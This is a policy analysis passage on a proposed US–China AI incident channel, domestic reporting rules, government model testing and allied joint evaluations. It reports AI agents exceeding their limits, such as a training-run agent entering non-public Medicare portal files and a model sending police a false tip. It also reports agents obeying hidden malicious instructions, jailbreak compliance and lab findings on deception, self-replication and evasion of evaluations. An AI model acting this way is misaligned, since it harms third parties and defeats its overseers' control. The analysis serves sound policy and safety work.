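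Chinese officials will want to know whether the agent left anything behind and whether anyone told it to go there. The second question matters more, because an agent that enters a port's systems by accident looks much like one sent to spy. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A notice can't prove good faith, since a government could send one to cover a real operation. But it can include times and network addresses for the port's technicians to check against their own logs, which a government that was spying would rarely want them to do.

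Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The port incident is an accident, so technicians could handle most of it. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or equally critical infrastructure, she told VOA, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly. The technicians therefore need a way to reach a minister at any hour. To close the case, the company would explain the cause, the port would confirm that it had fixed the flaw, and both governments would keep the same short record.

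### Who would run the channel

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS set out provisional recommendations after the May summit in Beijing. They propose a voluntary channel mostly limited to technical facts. Neither country would use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. Only the United States and China would be members, unlike the international incident registry that some scientists want.

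They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance does not qualify. Attacks that clearly come from a government belong in other channels. But officials often won't know in the first hours whether an incident is an accident or an attack, so the channel would have to accept unclear cases and pass some of them to other channels later.

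Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, as it has experience running a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal evaluator of frontier models, would supply technical knowledge and contacts with companies. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, or the regulator could run it alone. Karson and Koh prefer these civilian bodies because political shocks may disrupt military links more easily.

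In practice, Washington has split this work between departments. The Treasury, under Bessent, negotiated the channel. In October the White House's AI task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design the process by which companies report incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If the State Department ran the line to Beijing, diplomats would send notices based on reports collected by a military department. The government would have to decide in advance who can approve a notice at night.

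Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two sides need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way to classify incidents, but do not need to trust each other first. His list is close to the American proposal, so the two governments may find it easier to agree on the basic design than on the threshold.

### What companies have to report at home

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October it said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, adds that the task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The report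 mentioned no penalties and no way of checking compliance.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that no federal law clearly backs that "must". The task force was still considering mandatory reporting a week later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). By November it was offering incentives instead, and officials asked federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that companies would report more, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story.

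NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate agents. The ninth is to notify the U.S. government. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, and a "near-miss" as an event that came close to that. The agencies treat an agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so the definition excludes such cases. A channel that used this definition would miss much of the misuse that Karson and Koh want to cover.

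The nearest Chinese equivalent is a cybersecurity rule, the *Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, in force since November 2025. It sets much shorter deadlines than the American rules. The table compares the main duties. The state deadlines come from Fischer and Presta, and those for American critical infrastructure come from The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

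| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task force statement, 9 October 2026 | AI developers | Security incidents involving their models | "Immediately", with no number of hours |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
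| US critical infrastructure rule, likely from early 2027 | Most companies in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incidents that they suffer | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Network operators | Cyber incidents above the lowest of four grades | Four hours for most operators, one hour for critical infrastructure |

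The short Chinese deadlines would help in only some cases. The measures cover harm to networks, data and the services that run on them, so a Chinese port would have to report a break-in quickly once it noticed. But a Chinese AI company whose agent broke into an American port might not have to report anything, because its own network would be unharmed. The American critical infrastructure rule has the same gap. It requires the company that suffers the incident to report it, but in an AI accident the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

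The state laws place the duty on developers, but Fischer and Presta note that no breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definition of a critical safety incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 proposal, would use a much broader definition. Before releasing a model, a company would explain in writing why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the company would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If a company had claimed that its agent could not leave a test environment, an escape would count even if it did no harm. But the company would write these claims only before a public release, so the rule might not cover a model still in training.

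### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

Australia is investigating an incident caused by an OpenAI model that was still in training. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running the experimental model, which it did not intend to release, on a research question about public spending on medicines. An agent found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

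OpenAI discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in in July, when it began reviewing earlier training runs. Its staff had noted the Medicare case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents. On 10 September the company emailed a publicly listed government address. An official saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

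The email came 84 days after the break-in. For the first 55 of those days, nobody at OpenAI had identified the break-in. A channel between governments could not have shortened that delay, but better monitoring might have. Other developers have also been slow to detect incidents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

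OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before emailing Australia. Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. If a domestic rule had required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours of 12 August, American officials would have learned of it by 15 August, 26 days before Australia got its email, and could have warned Australia then. The rule would have had to cover break-ins that hurt nobody.

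A channel alone could have removed only the delay after that. Messages would have gone to a named officer who expected them instead of to the public inbox, and an agreed route for passing them upwards could have saved most of the nine days. With a working reporting duty as well, Australia's leaders might have known in the third week of August instead of around 20 September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A US–China channel should likewise accept an incomplete first notice, provided the sender supplies the missing details later.

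Suppose the portal had belonged to the Chinese government. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, would clearly require a notice. Kyle Chan's focus on serious physical or economic harm probably would not, and Karson and Koh's definition would not either, because the incident endangered nobody and needed no large-scale response. Yet Beijing would have good reason to suspect espionage if it found an American agent in a state health database, and a notice could help prevent that misunderstanding. I think the governments need a low threshold for routine written notices, met whenever an agent enters the other government's systems without permission, and a high threshold for urgent calls.

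Even the low threshold needs careful wording. OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites. On one, the agents seem to have downloaded only material that was already public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed. A government might reasonably not report that, or mention it only in a monthly summary.

### False alarms, secrets and unanswered calls

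A low threshold would produce more false alarms, and officials who receive too many notices may stop reading them. The numbers look manageable so far. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour during training or testing that four American developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, which is around one a week worldwide, and only some of those would involve China. The author's own tally of all cases is over 80, which would mean two or three a week if the same share reached outsiders. A mistaken notice would usually take technicians some hours to deal with. It could do more harm if the receiving side shut down a hospital's computers as a precaution, so each notice should state how sure the sender is.

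Notices could also expose capabilities and weaknesses. If Washington tells Beijing how an American agent got into a Chinese port, it reveals something about what American agents can do. If it asks for help with a Chinese agent in an American hospital, it reveals that the hospital is vulnerable. The two sides can limit what they disclose by leaving out the model's design and training details. A notice still has to identify the flaw so the port can fix it, but that flaw is in the port's own system, and an agent has already used it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

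The poor record of US–China hotlines is a bigger problem than either of these. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. Karson and Koh add that China left a separate defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on that line also require 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless while an uncontrolled AI agent was in a power grid.

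Karson and Koh would have civilian specialists run the line and use it regularly for routine exchanges. This should help after a small accident, when both sides want to know what happened, but I am less sure about a large one. An American agent that shut down a Chinese hospital would put Beijing in much the same position as in 1999, with Chinese victims and an American claim that it was a mistake. Beijing might again stay silent on purpose. The first notice should therefore be in writing, so that Chinese technicians can act on it even if their leaders refuse to answer the phone.

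China might also use the channel as leverage by demanding concessions for taking part or suspending it if the chip dispute worsens. After the Shenzhen summit, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned that the fallout from Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia could still cause a major escalation in the technology war, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

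Karson and Koh reply that leverage is weak when both sides think they need the channel. They see signs that Beijing does. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. All the disclosed cases in the TechRadar count came from American developers. Chinese companies may simply disclose less, but for now China would probably receive more notices than it sent. If Beijing suspended the channel, it would lose warnings about American agents in its own networks.

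## How the United States and China test AI models, including each other's

The US government already tests Chinese models and publishes the scores. Chinese laboratories also test models, but they cannot download the strongest American ones. Any exchange of testing practices would start from this unequal access and from a dispute over whether Chinese companies built their models partly by copying American ones.

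### Who tests models in Washington

The main American tester is CAISI, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI knows more about evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two countries' bureaucracies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can make recommendations but can't stop a release.

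CAISI's position within the administration is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing evaluations. It published reports on two Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended quickly or did not cover them.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June caused the pause and brought the security agencies into testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days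 before releasing them to other partners.

If a company planned a release for October, it could let the NSA run the benchmark in September. If the agencies found that the model could break into industrial control software, they could use the remaining weeks to warn power companies. The company could decline the test, or take it and still release the model on schedule. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

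*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. Keeping the benchmark secret stops attackers from learning which capabilities worry the NSA most, but it also means American officials couldn't show their Chinese counterparts the test or the threshold.

Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with the national laboratories on classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon.

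### Who tests models in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. China presents it as the equivalent of other countries' safety institutes, but unlike CAISI, it did not appear to be set up to test models when it was examined four months after its launch. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which reports this, suggests that a network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who called for cooperation in Munich.

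Several of the member institutions do run tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most relevant work, including a framework for managing frontier risks that it wrote with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence can also test models, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

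Other bodies hold the legal power. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments, and it decides which generative AI services may operate through a registration system. The industry ministry shapes technical standards, the planning agency directs investment, and the police and intelligence ministries handle cyber threats. The military also has an interest in the technology. The Foreign Ministry represents China in talks, but it relies on outside experts for technical advice and can't give orders to the other ministries.

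Beijing has more control over releases than Washington does, because American companies need no clearance comparable to the approval China's Cyberspace Administration gives chatbots. But the agency deals mainly with online information and public opinion, so its approval is weak evidence of whether the underlying model can write malware. China's closest thing to an official list of frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025. The framework covers cyber misuse; nuclear, biological and chemical misuse; and loss of control, and it includes a system for grading these risks.

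### Experts without authority

The Asia Society calls this division of labour an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who understand the tests can't make binding decisions, which are left to people who don't run tests. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Chinese view from Tsinghua University, uses the same phrase and adds that much of the expertise lies outside government, in companies and universities.

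The gap would show if a Chinese delegate asked what score on a hacking test would lead the United States to delay a model. A CAISI scientist could explain the test but couldn't promise a delay. A Treasury official could take the question back to Washington, but the NSA would probably refuse to disclose its threshold. If the Americans asked the same question, a researcher from Shanghai could describe the laboratory's own danger levels, but only the ministries or the party leadership could say whether the government would act on them.

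The Asia Society argues that without agencies able to follow up, an endorsement by two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". That closely describes the results of September 2026. But trade negotiators agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel without settling who evaluates models, so this gap has done more to limit what the talks can achieve than to prevent them. Designating counterparts and introducing them to each other would help. American officials, including CAISI's, have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

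### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025, testing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

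The security results were much worse. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords in CAISI's simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

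In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1, with 56.2% against 54.8% on a set of real software repairs. In a test of political censorship, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when the test was in Chinese and 7% when it was in English. Two governments could easily get different results from the same questions if each used its own language.

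The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 introduced a more ambitious measure, the number of months by which China trails. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and combined them with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results, much as an examiner can rank students who took exams of different difficulty. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. CAISI found that, among earlier American models, DeepSeek's score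 was closest to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

DeepSeek's own tests had shown V4 Pro performing as well as American systems only two months older. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different benchmarks. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its selection more credible than DeepSeek's.

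GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), followed in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its general abilities as similar to those of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities as similar to those of one released four months earlier. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, and it refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit as an agent, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

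Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, one of several joint exercises among allies. In one test the model had to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

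Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did in about half the cases. Even on this fairly standard test, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. If one agency's figures can differ by more than two points within weeks, two governments shouldn't read much into a gap of that size.

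### What the Shanghai AI Laboratory measured

The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the best-known Chinese evaluation in July 2025. It tested 18 Chinese and American models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area, the laboratory used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for an intolerable risk.

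No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. A second edition in February 2026 covered five of the areas again, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical tests.

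In September 2025, CAISI found American models well ahead of DeepSeek at hacking. Two months earlier, the Shanghai laboratory had found every model below its warning level for hacking. These results are consistent, because the leading model can still be fairly harmless and a model eight months behind it can be dangerous. The Shanghai approach is more useful for a shared warning system because officials need to know when to act. But it depends on the laboratory's judgment of where to set each warning level, and CAISI's rankings don't.

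The two countries' categories overlap in some places and not in others.

| Risk | American government tests | Chinese tests and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CAISI's public reports and the NSA's classified benchmark | One of the Shanghai laboratory's seven areas; listed in the national framework |
| Biology and chemistry | CAISI counts how often models answer sensitive biology questions | A Shanghai area in 2025; listed in the national framework |
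| Nuclear weapons | Classified tests by the Energy Department | Listed in the national framework |
| Loss of control | Absent from CAISI's reports on Chinese models | Deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion |
| Hijacking of agents | A regular part of CAISI's reports | Outside the seven Shanghai areas |
| Political content | CAISI counts agreement with Communist Party positions as a defect | The Cyberspace Administration polices online content and public opinion |

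Political content is unsuitable for joint testing, since a model that satisfies China's regulator will tend to fail the American test. Hacking is the best match in theory, but the two governments also hack each other, and American officials have accused China of breaking into critical infrastructure. The Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks might be an easier place to start, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons. But the best American nuclear tests are top secret, and CAISI's biology test records only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right.

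### How far behind China is

Officials in both countries often summarize these tests with a single number, the size of the American lead. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It had put the gap at six to ten months during 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish account of a Financial Times story. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

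| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, spring 2026, as CAISI reads its data | V4 Pro on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
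| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of top models | Around 3% |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models generally | Possibly up to 9 months |

A three-point gap in scores and a lag of several months can describe the same situation, because scores can differ only slightly on tests where both countries' models score almost perfectly, such as the mathematics competitions. The estimated lag also depends on which fields are tested. Some of the fall in CAISI's estimate, from eight months in May to six in July, may come from a change in the tests rather than from Chinese progress. V4 Pro's result in May included a test of abstract reasoning, in which it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and GLM-5.2's results in July had no such test.

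In May CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap, and added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Companies' own claims are even harder to use. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that in August Zhipu announced its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Most Chinese testers couldn't check Mythos 5's score.

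### Open models and closed ones

CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It then repeated some of the tests Z.ai had reported to check that it had set the model up correctly, and used Z.ai's recommended wording for mathematics problems, which raised the scores by 5–10%. Chinese testers could do the same with an American open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not with the strongest American models.

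Developers normally put filters around a closed model to block dangerous requests. American companies let CAISI test their models' capabilities with these filters switched off. A Chinese laboratory can at most use the public version, and American restrictions may prevent even that.

Suppose an American model can write working attacks for half of a set of flaws, but its filters block four in five attempts regardless of difficulty. CAISI would record 50%, and a tester in Shanghai would record 10%. The Shanghai figure would accurately describe what an ordinary customer could do but badly understate what someone who stole the weights could do. A Chinese official couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model was weak or well guarded.

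American and British testers were briefly in a similar position with Kimi K3. They tested it after Moonshot launched it but before the company published its weights, and they ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. As a result, their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark and was less certain than for other models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, American testers would routinely face these limits.

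The current openness has limits too. Testers can't use downloaded weights to assess a stronger model that a company keeps for itself, or to see how the company's own service behaves, since the company may add filters. And CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so it measured how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, without retraining it.

Chinese researchers argue that no one can properly assess an AI system's safety without access to it. They are right about what testing requires, but officials in Washington tend to interpret the argument as a request for sensitive American technology.

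### Science and trade policy

When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, follow the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. The evaluation accordingly included figures on price and adoption, which have little to do with safety but would interest companies selling American AI. It reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

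Some headline comparisons also make small differences sound large. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the rates for V3.1 were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for American models.

In the safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models had their developers' filters on, but CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights, without whatever filters Z.ai uses on its own service. CAISI acknowledges that testing that service might have produced different results. The comparison is fair for someone worried about criminals downloading the model, but unfair to Z.ai when a bank is choosing between two online services. The distinction could affect government purchases, since CAISI has agreed to support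 evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST.

The tests are still good science in several respects. CAISI describes its methods, gives margins of error and publishes results that favour China. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. The British government put its name to the Kimi K3 findings. The numbers are probably sound, and trade policy mainly affects what is tested, what is compared and how the results are announced.

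Chinese readers often see only the policy. In September Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, carried a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The translation's editors wrote that such "security threats" are ultimately used to lobby for suppressing China. Seventy-two hours would be very little time for good testing, since CAISI needed about three weeks to test GLM-5.2.

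According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The report raises the same questions as CAISI's do, because the flaw may be real but reporting it also helps Chinese companies at the expense of an American one. Xiao warns that such moves by both countries could damage the dialogue their governments have agreed to restart.

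A good test result might not help a Chinese model much in Washington. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is possible, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But if no test can clear a model, its maker gains nothing by cooperating with the testers. Qian sees a similar problem with the American lead in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Evaluations have consistently put China behind, yet when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

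### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies including the NSA accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company might send an American model a million programming problems through ordinary accounts, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need to steal the American model's weights. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

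Test scores can't establish whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly at developing exploits. This is plausible because the filters on American models block many hacking requests, so a copier would collect few good examples. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into training it to hack. The American companies' records of who sent which requests would be better evidence, but sharing them with Beijing would help copiers avoid detection in the future.

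The accusation affects how Washington reads Chinese test results. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. On this view, a good score for a Chinese model is evidence of theft as well as a safety finding. After K3's release, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The June executive order that set up classified testing, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also promises to protect American intellectual property from adversaries.

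Bessent and He Lifeng still met twelve days after the accusation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings, once they trusted each other more. Xiao would like both sides to avoid new sanctions just before talks.

Testing will be hard to separate from the dispute, because an evaluation looks a lot like distillation to a model's developer. One of CAISI's hacking tests has 285 challenges, with a budget of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If that budget applies to each challenge, a full run could use 285 million tokens, and the tester would keep the answers to score them. An American company that saw such traffic from a Chinese account would have little reason to assume it came from a safety laboratory.

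## Joint testing among allied governments, and the dispute over British access

British government testers rarely have this problem, because American developers know who they are and have usually let them test new models before release. Since 2024, Britain and other countries friendly to the United States have also run the same tests in parallel to see whether their results match. The first time, their results differed, even though they were testing a model anyone can download on mathematics problems meant for schoolchildren.

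### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs these exercises. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

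The new name changed less than it might seem, because the members had always spent more effort comparing test methods than looking for dangers. It matched the mood in Washington, where the government had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the institute has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

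The United States helped lead the first joint exercise but did not take part in the second or third. It remained a member of the Network, and the other members kept using its work. The hacking tests in the third exercise ran on CAISI's software, and the Network's first written guidance builds on a NIST document.

China is not a member, and secrecy alone doesn't explain why. The members worked mostly with public benchmarks, and the first exercise used an open model, so a laboratory in Shanghai could have run the same tests without receiving anything sensitive. However, the laboratory and American officials would have had to share their code and logs with each other.

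### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer, to see whether the model makes one up. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The teams knew that the first two were too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to study the process of testing together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores.

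| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but their results still differed by more than five points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long each team allowed that text to be. If a model works out the right number but reaches the length limit before writing it down, the program marks the problem wrong. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

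The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger, and it came from a choice. The F1 score combines precision *P*, how much of the model's answer is correct, with recall *R*, how much of the correct answer the model gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team asked it to reason in steps and improved the instructions for this test, and the team's score was 9.4 points higher than Britain's. Neither approach is a mistake, because the British score is closer to what a casual user would get and the American score is closer to what a determined user would get.

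Only the American team ran the language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The test may have caused part of this gap, because the team gave Llama worked examples in English even when the question was in another language.

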